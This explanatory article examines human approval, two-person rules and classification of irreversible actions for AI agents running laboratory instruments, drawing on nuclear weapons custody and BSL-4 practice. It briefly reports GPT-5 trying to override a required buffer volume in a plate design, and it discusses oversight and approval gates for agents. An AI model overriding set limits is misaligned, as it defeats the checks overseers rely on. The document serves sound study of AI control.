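# Two-person rules and human sign-off for irreversible laboratory actions by AI agents

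## What is human sign-off for an AI agent in a laboratory?

Human sign-off is a named person's recorded approval, which an action needs before it can proceed. That person is called the approver. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools or instruments. In a laboratory that AI agents operate, the action is usually a physical step performed by an instrument, such as adding a reagent, heating a sample or emptying a plate into the waste.

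Laboratory robots moved liquids between tubes long before language models existed, but they followed programs that people had written. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, machines run them, and the results guide the next choice. By 2023, language models were making some of these choices. According to R&D World, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published one such system, Coscientist, in *Nature* that December. *AutoLabs*, by Gihan Panapitiya and colleagues, describes how Coscientist used the model GPT-4 to break a synthesis goal into steps, look up the hardware documentation and send commands to cloud laboratories, which are automated laboratories that customers run remotely through software.

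A technician can refuse a dangerous or foolish instruction, but an obedient agent will carry it out. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and engineers add interlocks, which are software or hardware checks that automatically block an action when a stated condition is not met. But a harmful instruction can look like routine work to the model and stay within every limit the interlocks enforce, so a person may have to refuse it. The question is whether an agent should wait for a person's approval before taking a high-consequence action that is irreversible, meaning that nobody can practically undo its effects, and whether one person's approval is enough.

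### From a request to a moving instrument

AutoDNA is a system for experiments on DNA and RNA at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) prints both a user's request to the system and the resulting code. The user asked for a nucleic acid test, which looks for a particular genetic sequence in a sample. The system was to record the fluorescence every five minutes and count any sample with a reading above 3,000 as positive.

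A planning agent turned the request into three steps: mix the reagents, incubate them, and measure the fluorescence. A programming agent then wrote commands for the pipette to transfer and mix the liquids, the robotic arm to cap the tube and carry it to a thermal cycler (a machine that holds samples at chosen temperatures), the cycler to run at 39 degrees for five minutes, and the arm to take the tube to the fluorometer. While checking its code, the programming agent found that it had left out a reagent transfer. Without the correction, the cycler and the fluorometer would have run on empty wells. An execution agent scheduled the commands around the instruments' existing jobs, ran them, and returned the measurements to the planning agent.

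The code controls the machine through a driver, software that translates between a computer and a device. A driver has few basic commands. In the Model Hardware Standard, a specification from the AI developer Anthropic, they are "read", such as getting a temperature, and "write", such as setting one. AutoDNA's equivalent for the thermal cycler has two functions, one to set the temperature and one to start. Reading a sensor rarely does harm, so approval at this level mostly concerns the commands that change something.

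A laboratory can make a person approve at any of four points on this path:

1. when the user submits the request, before an agent has planned anything;
2. when the agent has written a procedure, with its reagents, amounts and temperatures;
3. when the control code is complete but the scheduler has not yet released it;
4. when a single command reaches the driver, just before the instrument moves.

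If the agent designs its next experiment from the last result, the final three points recur in every cycle. Where people still load reagents by hand, they also have an informal veto, because the instrument can't dispense a reagent they haven't loaded.

An approver can judge different things at different levels of instruction. Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?* contrasts "measure how this enzyme behaves across these conditions" with "move this pipette tip from A1 to B3". A scientist can assess the first as science but cannot tell from it what will end up in which tube. The second is exact but gives almost no indication of whether the liquid in A1 should go anywhere. For approval at the driver to mean much, the screen must show the purpose of the experiment as well as the command.

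### Five arrangements

Laboratories can place people along this path in five ways, which differ in who decides, when, and on what information.

| Arrangement | Who decides | When | On what information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | One approver | Just before each single action | The command or step, plus whatever context the software displays |
| Campaign approval | One approver | Once, before a series of experiments | The plan and its limits, such as permitted reagents, volumes and instruments |
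| Two-person rule | Two authorised people, each able to recognise a wrong act | At the action, by being present or by consenting | The act itself, or the request for it, which both must understand |
| Committee review | A committee | Before the work begins | A written description of the proposed research |
| Supervision with a stop button | An operator | During the run, if something looks wrong | Camera pictures, instrument readings and logs |

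How strict per-action approval is depends on what the laboratory counts as one action. Anthropic reported that its model Claude learned to align a laser by adjusting it, watching the beam through a camera and adjusting again. Claude then turned what it had learned into a script that did the whole alignment as a single command. Requiring approval for each driver command would give the approver a long string of requests for that job, while requiring it for each script would give them only one, but they would have to understand the script.

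Under campaign approval, the agent acts without asking again while it stays within the plan. Much of the protection therefore depends on the plan's limits, and interlocks can enforce those that engineers can express as numbers or lists. Committee review happens even earlier, at the proposal stage. The usual example is the institutional biosafety committee (IBC), the local committee that reviews research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids under the US NIH Guidelines. Its members judge whether the project may go ahead and under what conditions, but they are not present when the instrument runs.

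A supervised run with a stop button continues until someone objects, whereas the other four arrangements require someone to agree before anything happens. A stop button may suit a twenty-hour incubation, but it is poor protection against an irreversible step that an instrument finishes in a second.

The two-person rule sets how many people must consent, and a laboratory could apply it to a single command or to the plan for a whole campaign. Laboratories can also combine different kinds of sign-off. For example, a committee might approve the project, one scientist might approve the week's experiments, and two people might approve the one step in those experiments that would destroy an irreplaceable sample.

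### How far autonomy has gone in 2026

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reported on a joint project with Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that runs a cloud laboratory. Cell-free protein synthesis uses the machinery of cells to make proteins without living cells, and it is expensive. OpenAI's model GPT-5 designed batches of mixtures, and the laboratory ran them and returned the measurements to the model for the next batch. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates and cut the cost of the test protein by 40 per cent compared with the best earlier result. According to WKNO's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026), the machines are one-armed robots in glass cases, and a track carries samples between them.

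*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes how the work was split. GPT-5 wrote each design as a structured file for a 384-well plate. A validation schema, a set of machine-readable rules that acted as a kind of interlock, checked the layout, controls, reagent stock and permitted volumes. Enough designs failed that the researchers had GPT-5 generate twice as many as they needed. Ginkgo's control software, Catalyst, then turned the files that passed into instrument runs.

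People did a lot of work around this loop. Ginkgo's staff wrote every Catalyst protocol, because the team chose to keep GPT-5 within fixed operating limits. They also prepared, loaded and unloaded the reagents and consumables, and changed the stock solutions when repeated measurements of the same mixture varied too much. They reviewed GPT-5's list of requested reagents and bought those they could find on the market, which excluded most of the enzymes. Both Ginkgo founders whom WKNO interviewed stressed that people must still supply the right questions and constraints.

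Smith and colleagues do not describe anyone approving individual plates. In the first three rounds, another language model, acting as a principal investigator, scored the designs that had passed the schema. In the next two, the team chose among them at random, and in the last it scored GPT-5's reasoning against a rubric written by human experts. People set the goal, the ingredients and the protocols, and the model worked within them. Of the five arrangements, this is the closest to campaign approval, though the paper records no formal signature.

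Two of the 480 plates in the main series had basic design faults, which the team discovered only after the run. In one, GPT-5 had tried to override the required volume of a base buffer to make room for other reagents, which pushed the reactions over their volume limit. The team added a rule against this. In the other, an error in converting nanolitres to microlitres left every well with only glucose and ribose, a mixture that cannot make protein. A biochemist who read the second design beforehand would have had a fair chance of noticing the error. The stakes were low and the loss was small, but finding such faults only after the run would matter more if the material were scarce or dangerous.

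A person could have approved each plate, because 580 plates over six months is a little more than three a day, few enough for one scientist to review. But each plate needs several additions of liquid to hundreds of wells, and nobody could usefully approve those one at a time.

Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, launched in August, covers how AI agents connect to instruments. It works with any device that has a programmable interface and with AI models from any developer. The user describes the equipment in ordinary language, including facts that are not in the code, such as the weight of a robotic arm. The driver uses this description to produce a reference file for the agent, which lists what the device can measure, what the agent may adjust and which safety limits apply. The agent can then run several instruments together, change settings as results arrive and, in some cases, recover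 from hardware errors without help.

According to Anthropic, people describe the machines, start the work and supply the physical understanding that Claude lacks. The company wrote that Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still requires expert oversight, and researchers in the pilot projects sometimes had to correct it. Anthropic's announcement describes enforced safety limits but no approval step. Such limits can keep a heater below a set temperature, but they cannot establish whether anyone wanted the sample heated.

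Anthropic also does physical biology experiments, both in its own facilities and with outside partners, as its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, confirmed in a September interview with Reuters carried by Business Standard. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic wants to extend Claude's ability to direct robotic units with limited human intervention. Kauderer-Abrams said laboratory automation was in its "very early innings", and a spokesperson called human oversight and involvement essential for safety. Neither said who approves which actions, so "oversight" could mean any of the five arrangements, including the weakest, an operator within reach of a stop button.

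AutoDNA, a platform that coordinates more than 20 instruments, appeared in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. In *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, 中村 (2026) reports that it wrote digital data into DNA, stored the DNA, read it back and recovered the data without error, in a run of 11,382 instrument operations. People restock the reagents and consumables and maintain the machines.

Wu and colleagues are more explicit about approval than the other developers. Their preprint of July 2025 states that the whole workflow, from the user's request to the validated result, runs "without human intervention". In one demonstration, a user asked for the best possible yield in DNA synthesis and, as a second priority, the shortest time. The user made no further decisions. Over several rounds the agents chose a washing buffer, added a surfactant and raised the concentrations of the enzyme and other ingredients until the yield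 passed 98 per cent. They then shortened the reaction and stopped when the yield dropped. The agents also wrote the control code, a task that Ginkgo's staff had kept for themselves. IT之家's *上海交大构建 AI 原生科学实验室 AutoDNA 装置*, a Chinese report on the *Nature* version, lists program checks and tracking of the instruments' status among the system's functions, so there are interlocks between the code and the machines, but no human approver.

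Developers can build human approval into the system. AutoLabs, which Panapitiya and colleagues made at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, turns a chemist's request into instructions for a single laboratory robot. It checks its own protocol against a checklist, repeatedly if necessary, and its safeguards include human review before execution. It is a more modest system than the others. The team tested it on five benchmark experiments and carried out two in full on the physical robot. R&D World reports that results improved markedly when an expert systems engineer worked with it. The engineer still missed some errors, including omitted stirring commands and an unintended delay that disabled a timed experiment.

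## Which laboratory actions cannot be undone?

The stirring commands that AutoLabs' reviewer missed would probably have done little harm, because a chemist with more reagents can run the procedure again. Other mistakes are harder to undo. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that a wrong command to a physical laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce material or create a safety hazard. To require sign-off for irreversible actions, a laboratory has to recognise them before they happen.

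An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects afterwards at an acceptable cost. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein starts from the point that every action is irreversible in one sense, because nobody gets the time back. He treats irreversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how much it would cost to restore the earlier state and how long it would take. *Revisable by Design* (2026) applies a similar test to AI agents and counts an action as irreversible when nothing can compensate for it or when compensation costs too much.

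Whether a recovery is acceptable depends partly on time. A laboratory can replace a wasted enzyme with next week's delivery, but that is too late if the experiment has to finish this Friday. Recovery also gets harder as other people build on the changed state. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested this in *Can You Undo It?* with software agents that edit files. When a colleague had edited the file after the agent, restoring the saved original erased the colleague's work.

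Whether an action can be undone also depends on who bears the loss. A company can replace a robotic arm, but money can't restore the health of a technician whom the arm has injured. Sunstein argues that some losses differ in kind from money, though they aren't infinitely valuable. An injury to someone who never agreed to the risk is a clear example. A laboratory should therefore not call an action recoverable just because it can absorb its own financial losses.

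Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state, it must be possible to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have already seen, received or acted on the change. Physical material is harder to restore than a file, which can be rebuilt from a copy. Data about a blood sample cannot recreate the blood, so the laboratory has to keep some of the sample in reserve.

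### Irreversibility and severity

Sunstein observes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but calls for no particular precautions. Similarly, American courts asked to halt a project before trial require the threatened harm to be serious as well as irreparable. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) describe an approval gate that sorts an agent's actions by whether anyone can undo them and by how much damage they could do. In a laboratory, this gives four combinations.

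| | Minor harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | Putting a common buffer in the wrong well | Growing a dangerous culture in containment, while staff can still destroy it |
| Irreversible | Using up a unique sample, in most cases | Letting that culture escape, or infecting a person with it |

Losing a unique sample is usually minor because only an experiment is lost. The loss is severe if, for example, the sample is the last tissue from a patient whose relatives need a diagnosis.

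The culture is harder to classify because its place in the table can change even if the material does not. Batalis (2024) points out in *Anticipating Biological Risk* that a pathogen or toxin that stays fully contained will not infect or poison anyone. While the culture is contained, the laboratory can destroy it by sterilising the vessel. Once it leaves containment, it belongs one row lower in the table, where the harm is both severe and irreversible. A permanent label on the material would not reflect that change.

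### The last point of recall

The last point of recall is the last moment when the laboratory can still return to the earlier state without unacceptable loss. Refusing approval after that moment has no effect. If the approver decides weeks earlier, they won't have seen results that might change the decision, and the plan may change in the meantime. Approval should therefore come shortly before the last point of recall, with enough time for the approver to read the request and for a refusal to reach the machine.

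The last chance to stop an irreversible action can come well before the step that looks dangerous. If a sample doesn't survive refreezing, that chance comes before the thaw, even if the test that uses the sample runs hours later. If an instrument performs five steps without a pause and nobody can interrupt it, the last chance comes before the first step.

In the self-driving laboratory described in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), the agent proposes an objective, a method, the wells it may draw from and the maximum number of times it may inject sample into the instrument. A person must approve this plan before anything enters the instrument's queue. The agent then runs without further sign-off, while software checks each submission against the approved limits.

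The table applies the rule to six general kinds of action.

| Action | Last point of recall | What the laboratory can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Consuming a sample | Before the instrument thaws, opens or draws the material | Repeat the work, if it kept a reserve |
| Making a self-replicating material | Before it can leave containment; if its escape would be severe, before anyone makes it | Destroy it, while it is still contained |
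| Exposing an animal or a person | Before contact | Treat the effects, without restoring the earlier state |
| Moving material out of containment | Before the container crosses the boundary | Bring it back, if the container stayed sealed and clean |
| Shipping it | Before the carrier takes the parcel | Ask the carrier or recipient to return or destroy it |
| Discharging waste | Before the valve to the drain opens | Clean up, often only in part |

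Self-replicating material has two entries because containment can fail by accident. Batalis lists procedural errors, splashes and spills, needle punctures, animal bites and engineering failures among the incidents that can infect laboratory staff. No one decides whether an accident happens, so if an escape would be severe, the last decision a person can be sure of making is whether to create the material. A chemical spill dilutes as it spreads, but an organism may multiply, and an infection can pass beyond the first person. Batalis suggests that cloud laboratories, which did not have to meet any biosecurity requirements in December 2024, could have humans review requested experiments.

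Under Waghmare and Sufi's test, shipping material becomes irreversible at the handover, because the laboratory then needs someone else's help to get it back. Once the recipient has opened the parcel or passed some of the material on, the laboratory may not know whom to ask for its return. Sending a sensitive result or design is worse, because the recipient can't return what they have learned.

Engineers can sometimes extend the time in which an action can be stopped. If a holding tank sits between the instrument and the drain, staff have a day to stop a discharge that would otherwise take a second. Keeping half of a sample in reserve has a similar effect. Waghmare and Sufi allow a saved copy to lower an action's class only if the software has confirmed the copy before the agent acts. The laboratory equivalent is to check that the reserve tube is in the freezer before the agent touches the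 other one.

### What is waiting worth?

Economists have a separate argument for pausing before an irreversible choice, which goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In Sunstein's account, they imagined officials deciding whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging. The officials could still log a preserved forest later, but they couldn't undo the logging. While they are unsure what the forest is worth, preserving it has extra value because they can use what they learn in the meantime.

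The two-period model in OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, carries over easily to a laboratory. Suppose an agent proposes to use the only tube of a sample today, in an experiment worth 60 units. A result due next week will show whether the tube would serve a much better experiment. There is a 25 per cent chance that it would, which would make the tube worth 160. Otherwise, keeping it is worth 20. If the laboratory waits and then runs the original experiment after all, the delay lowers that experiment's value from 60 to 56. The expected values are:

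- use the tube today: 60;
- keep it whatever the result: 0.25 × 160 + 0.75 × 20 = 55;
- wait for the result, then choose: 0.25 × 160 + 0.75 × 56 = 82.

If the laboratory compared only using the tube with keeping it, it would use it today, but waiting for the coming result is worth 22 units more. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) separates the value of learning from the net value of waiting. If the laboratory does not use the tube today, the value of learning is 26 units, because the best choice is worth 82 units with the result and 56 without it. The delay reduces the value by 4 units, so the net value of waiting is 22.

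Sign-off also makes the laboratory wait for information, but from the approver's examination instead of next week's result. If the approver learns nothing, the laboratory doesn't gain the 26 units and loses 4. The OECD chapter argues more generally that delay gains nothing when it can't reduce ignorance.

Waiting for approval can also cause irreversible losses. Sunstein warns that either choice in a decision may carry such losses. Cutting fossil fuel use, for instance, could increase reliance on nuclear energy, which has irreversible risks of its own. In a laboratory, cells die and enzymes lose activity while a request waits overnight, so for perishable material it makes more sense to get approval before the run starts.

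The argument is also a weaker guide to how much caution to take. The OECD chapter cites an estimate for forests in Costa Rica in which the value of keeping options open was positive but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. If laboratories are similar, a better estimate of the possible harm will often improve the decision more than a refined calculation of the value of waiting. And nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that a new organism will escape. For catastrophic risks, Sunstein's earlier article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes a separate principle that calls for special precautions against the worst case.

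### Gradual harm and unfamiliar actions

An agent that draws a twentieth of a sample twenty times uses it all up, even though plenty remains after each of the early draws. Small discharges of waste can also add up. A check that assesses each step separately will miss this cumulative effect. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a reversibility check for customer-service agents that scores a sequence of actions by its least reversible step. It is sensible that one irreversible step reduces the whole score to zero, but twenty harmless-looking draws would pass unless the rules also checked how much of the sample was left.

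The laboratory therefore has to classify running totals as well as individual steps. The injection budget described above limits the total for samples, and similar limits could cover the volume of waste in a day or the amount of culture in the building. An action's class can also depend on what the agent did earlier. In Waghmare and Sufi's system, once an agent has read data, any action that could send data outside moves to the strictest class unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs, including 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. This rule would have required approval for that action in all 29 attacks, compared with 18 under a simple distinction between reading and writing. The rule added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The whole improvement came from treating web access as a possible leak, and the replay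 did not test whether a person would have refused approval.

Waghmare and Sufi put unclassified actions in the strictest class by default. Economic reasoning supports this, since the uncertainty is large and someone can often reduce it with little effort. But research agents are meant to try new things, and a laboratory that sent every new combination to an approver would soon have a long queue. It can shorten the queue by first trying the action on a small, replaceable portion or with a harmless substitute. That doesn't help much if nobody knows whether something will multiply and spread, because a small portion can grow.

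### Who should classify the actions?

A laboratory can leave the sorting of actions to fixed rules, a human expert or the agent. Rules are fast and anyone can inspect them, but a mistake in a rule recurs every time the rule is applied. Waghmare and Sufi wrote rules for 536 software tools. Their program returned the class the rules prescribed in all 738 checks, which shows only that it follows the rules. When they tested some of the recovery claims, they found that the undo procedure for one action listed as fully restorable restored only part of the earlier state. A laboratory can test its own claims in the same way, for example by running a recovery procedure with coloured water.

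A human rater, Sufi, agreed with the registry on 75 of 148 tools and chose a stricter class for 67 and a looser one for six. This is weak evidence of how experts would rate the tools, because Sufi is a coauthor and mostly approved batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed. The reasons for disagreement, which are more useful than the count, included whether outsiders might have seen the change, who could carry out the recovery, and whether to allow for possible failures. A laboratory would have to settle the same questions for its own materials, and the people who handle those materials are best placed to do it.

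There is less evidence on letting an AI model judge. Kang and colleagues compared their handwritten rules with a language-model critic that assessed the agent's actions. On airline tasks, agents scored higher with the rules than with the critic for all six models tested, but on retail and telecoms tasks they did so in only two of the twelve comparisons. The scores measure how well the agents completed their tasks, not how much harm was prevented, and none of the tasks involved a physical instrument.

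The critic was also separate from the agent. An agent that classifies its own actions knows its plan in detail, but any errors in the plan carry over into the classification. GPT-5 confused nanolitres with microlitres in the Ginkgo experiments, and if it had been asked to judge the risk of that plate, it would presumably have used the same wrong volumes. It is safest for experts to write the rules and for software to apply them. Only a person may move an action to a looser class, though the agent may move it to a stricter one.

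## How does the two-person rule work in nuclear custody and in laboratories?

If one person can approve an exception or move an action to a looser class, the arrangement depends on that person being careful and honest. The armed forces have had the same problem with nuclear weapons for decades, and they address it with the two-person rule, which means never leaving anyone alone with a weapon. People who propose two approvers for dangerous laboratory work usually cite this rule.

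The US Air Force calls it the two-person concept and treats it as part of surety, the military's word for safety, security and control taken together. Under the surety instruction of the U.S. Air Force (2020), a commander must authorise at least two people to form a team. Each of them must:

- hold certification under a personnel reliability programme;
- know the surety requirements of the task;
- be able to detect an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure promptly;
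- have completed surety training;
- have the task as one of their assigned duties.

A guard who doesn't know what a correct connection looks like cannot be a partner under this definition, even if they watch the technician's every movement. The Air Force also requires partners to take immediate steps to stop an incorrect procedure.

The two-person rule applies in no-lone zones, the areas around nuclear weapons and certain critical components that nobody may occupy alone. The Air Force counts it as a violation if a lone person had the chance to tamper with a weapon, even if the weapon is untouched, and colleagues must report it. There is no violation if one member of a larger team steps into a lavatory from which nobody could reach the weapon and the others know where that person is.

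The Air Force also restricts who can pair with whom. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team, and the person controlling the entrance does not count as the partner of someone inside. An unqualified worker may enter to do a specific job only when a two-person team escorts them, and the escorts must be able to recognise mistakes in that job. The teams also exclude anyone with access to Sigma 14, the Energy Department's category for information about how someone could defeat a weapon's safeguards.

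When a team has to leave a component in storage, locks, alarms and seals take the team's place. The Air Force may secure the entrance with two padlocks that no one person can open alone, or fit the component with an indicator that shows whether anyone has opened it. A seal can't prevent tampering, but it can reveal it before the component goes back into use. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (January 2026), the policy directive above this instruction, updates the references and keeps the same priority on surety.

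### Launching a Minuteman missile

Launch officers for the Minuteman III, the United States' land-based intercontinental missile, work in pairs on 24-hour shifts 60 feet underground, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). They confirm each action on a checklist aloud.

1. A coded message arrives with the president's order. Both officers compare its code with a sealed authenticator, an envelope that holds the matching code. The envelope is in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one of them.
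2. The officers send a command that enables the missile. Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*, quotes an Air Force codes officer, Major Christopher Picinni, who compares this to cocking a pistol.
3. The officers turn the launch controls together. In the control centre described in the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, now part of a historic site, the launch switches were 12 feet apart, too far for one person to turn both keys. In Wiese's account, a key and three other switches have to turn at the same moment.
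4. This sends one launch vote to the missile. Another control centre, or an airborne command post, has to add a second vote.

The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) require both officers to authenticate the order before they send either command. A single launch command starts a timer of at least 30 minutes, which gives other crews at the centres monitoring the missile time to recognise the command and cancel it.

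Picinni said that one crew cannot launch alone, but this seems to depend partly on other crews watching. The Air Force requires staff to lock a missile in its safe position if one centre could send it a launch command and no other centre could monitor and cancel that command. This precaution would be unnecessary if a command from one centre could never take effect on its own.

Normally, at least two launch control centres must be able to monitor and stop every missile in a squadron. If only one can, the Air Force must either make the missiles safe or let that centre continue under restrictions. In peacetime, these restrictions require both officers in the centre to stay awake and allow the launch panel to hold only the code that inhibits a launch, so the centre can stop a launch but not start one. A laboratory could similarly let one approver stop an instrument but not release it while the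 second approver is away.

The system also has to make sure that an authorised launch happens. Wiese reports that several centres can override one that tries to block the launch. The Department of Energy's August 2026 order, *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons*, covers both unauthorised use and the denial of authorised use. A mistaken refusal matters less in a laboratory because most experiments can wait, so each approver can have a simple veto.

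Two officers are always on duty, but one may sleep while the codes are locked away, the seals are intact and the blast door is shut. Both must be awake and able to detect an unauthorised act if the authenticators are accessible, the door is unsecured or, with a few exceptions, a visitor is inside. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* reports that in 2013 the Air Force punished crews at two bases for leaving the door open while one officer slept. Both officers were present in each case, but the sleeping officer could not have detected an unauthorised act.

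Launch tests offer a closer parallel to laboratory work. The Air Force sends simulated launch commands to missiles in their silos, after maintenance crews have disconnected anything that could cause a real launch. A two-person team then makes a last-look inspection, and neither member may have belonged to the crew that prepared the missile. They physically confirm, among other things, that the ignition cable is disconnected and capped, the safety pins are in place and the guidance battery is out. If anyone enters the launch tube afterwards, the team has to inspect again. Because the inspectors check the missile itself, a false entry in the maintenance crew's records would not mislead them.

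### Coded locks and screened staff

Two custodians who agree to misuse a weapon can defeat the two-person rule. A permissive action link, a coded lock in a nuclear weapon or its attached equipment, makes this harder by blocking arming or launching until someone enters the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for all American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which were partly held by allied states. Some early versions had a five-number combination so that it could be split between two people, with only the middle number known to both. Later versions allow only a limited number of wrong attempts.

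Nobody aboard an American ballistic missile submarine has the combination to certain key safes until it is sent from elsewhere with the launch order. For Minuteman missiles, the U.S. Air Force forbids any individual, courier team or installation team from having all the codes and devices that would reveal how to launch one. In May 2025, the AI developer Anthropic listed a similar control, two-party authorisation, among its safeguards for access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

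A code protects a weapon only if it stays secret, and an organisation that fears a delay has a reason to make the code easy. The nuclear safety expert Bruce Blair said that Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missile force, set the Minuteman codes to eight zeros because it worried that the real ones would be unavailable in a crisis. He said launch checklists included the zeros until 1977. The Air Force told a congressional committee that it had never used such a code to enable a Minuteman missile. Whoever is right, a laboratory in a hurry could easily weaken its two-person rule in a similar way, for example by letting two approvers share a password.

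The Air Force also screens the custodians. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) requires continuous evaluation of the reliability of people who work with nuclear weapons. Wiese describes the personnel reliability programme as a check that staff are mentally, physically and personally fit for the work. The programme removes people who might launch without an order and people who might not turn their keys when ordered to. The second officer therefore checks the first, but has also been selected for willingness to carry out a valid order.

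### Who checks the president?

The two-person rule applies only below the president. The Department of Defense describes the president as the "sole authority" for the use of American nuclear weapons, and nobody else has to agree to the decision. The launch officers check that the order is genuine but do not judge whether it is wise, lawful or sane.

In late 1973, Major Harold Hering, who was training as a Minuteman missile officer at Vandenberg Air Force Base, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him out of training. When he could not get a satisfactory answer, he requested other duties, and the Air Force issued him an administrative discharge for failing to show acceptable leadership.

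Hering appealed. The Air Force told the board of inquiry that a launch officer did not need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, because he was a human being. The board ruled against him, and he left the service in 1975. General Russell Dougherty later claimed that Hering had set his own conditions for turning the keys. Hering disputed this, saying he had always been committed to following orders, though his conscience would be troubled if he knew nothing of the checks on the president.

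The Air Force had a practical reason for its position, since nobody could rely on the missiles to deter an attack if every launch officer judged the president's reasons. But the case also shows that the officers' consent covers little. Two officers can stop a forged order or a rogue colleague, but neither is supposed to stop a genuine order that is a terrible mistake.

In laboratory sign-off, a person needs to judge whether the action should happen at all, which is the question Hering's superiors ruled out. The approver will usually have no doubt that the request came from the agent, since the software can establish that. If a laboratory copied the launch procedure exactly, two people would confirm that the request was authentic and in the right format, then release it without judging the action itself.

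### How six nuclear missiles left Minot

A well-documented failure of nuclear custody happened during routine transport. On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The crew was supposed to be moving missiles without nuclear warheads. Each wing carried a pylon, a mount that holds several missiles, and the left pylon held the six nuclear-armed missiles.

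Four different groups should have checked the missiles before take-off, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. The Air Force's account in DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident* lists these failures among others:

- the crew that hauled the pylon to the aircraft did not inspect the missiles;
- the control centre did not verify the pylons' status in its database;
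- the aircraft's navigator inspected the pylon on the right wing, which was correctly disarmed, but not the one on the left.

The bomber then sat at Barksdale for nine hours before a crew came to unload it as scheduled, followed the ordinary procedure and found the warheads. The weapons had crossed the country without authorisation. A single competent inspection of the left pylon would have kept them at Minot.

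Adding people did not help because they did not carry out their checks. The procedure required four layers of checks, but nobody examined the pylon with the warheads. The navigator inspected only the right-hand pylon, and finding it in order could give false confidence about the other one. People may also take less care when they know that others will check, which is part of the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument about redundancy.

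The strict controls on nuclear weapons also depend on staff knowing that they are handling nuclear weapons. At Minot, staff treated the missiles as unarmed, so the two-person rule could not protect the warheads. Similarly, if an AI agent in a laboratory labelled a dangerous culture as harmless, its request would never reach the two approvers.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that, as part of its reforms, the Air Force stopped storing nuclear and non-nuclear weapons in the same structure and ordered placards on the non-nuclear ones to show whether they were trainers or empty missiles. Clear labels help every later check, including one by a person who is tired or in a hurry. The Air Force also relieved four senior officers of their commands, disciplined other personnel and withdrew one bomb wing's certification for its wartime mission.

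The Defense Science Board (2007), which advises the Pentagon, examined the systemic causes and made 16 recommendations. General Larry Welch, a former Air Force chief of staff, led its task force and testified before the Senate Armed Services Committee in February 2008. Welch says in *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*, published by Air & Space Forces Magazine, that the scope of nuclear inspections had narrowed over time until they no longer showed that units were ready.

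Kristensen, in *Defense Science Board*, describes a later review, three and a half years after the flight. The Board found that the Air Force had made progress but recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units. Together, the two reviews suggest that a few thorough inspections are more useful than many shallow ones.

### The dispute over maximum-containment laboratories

Biosafety Level 4 (BSL-4) laboratories have the strictest containment and handle viruses such as Ebola. The case for a two-person rule there grew out of the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army laboratory, who died before prosecutors could charge him. Investigators pointed to the late nights he had spent alone in his laboratory. It was BSL-3, one level below the maximum, but the accusation raised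 the question of whether anyone should be alone with a dangerous pathogen.

The Army already had a biological surety programme that, like the nuclear one, screened and monitored people with access to the most dangerous material. But laboratory directors resisted adopting the nuclear programme's requirement for a second person as well.

Directors of all the major American BSL-4 laboratories met in 2008 to consider three measures: two people present whenever anyone worked in containment, surveillance cameras, and radios or other links to qualified people outside. *Potential Impact of a 2-Person Security Rule on BioSafety Level 4 Laboratory* (LeDuc, Anderson and colleagues, 2009) reports their view that a two-person rule would make little difference during normal hours, when several people usually work near each other. It would matter in the evenings, at weekends and when colleagues finished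 their work at different times, because a second person would have to enter containment, or stay longer, only to satisfy the rule.

The directors objected that this observer would have no task and would add time pressure, stress, distractions and interruptions, which specialists in human performance regard as precursors of error. A rule against rare sabotage could therefore make common accidents more likely. The directors accepted that two people should be present for some kinds of work, such as handling monkeys, climbing ladders, moving heavy objects and supervising trainees, where the second person has something to do or can help if the first gets hurt.

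The directors preferred video. All American BSL-4 laboratories already had cameras that could follow a person through containment and record either continuously or when someone opened a freezer. Freezers usually also had an access system that recorded who had taken material out. Staff outside could see and respond to an emergency, and the laboratories could keep the recordings indefinitely. LeDuc and colleagues concluded that video was cheaper and gave better assurance of safety and proper handling.

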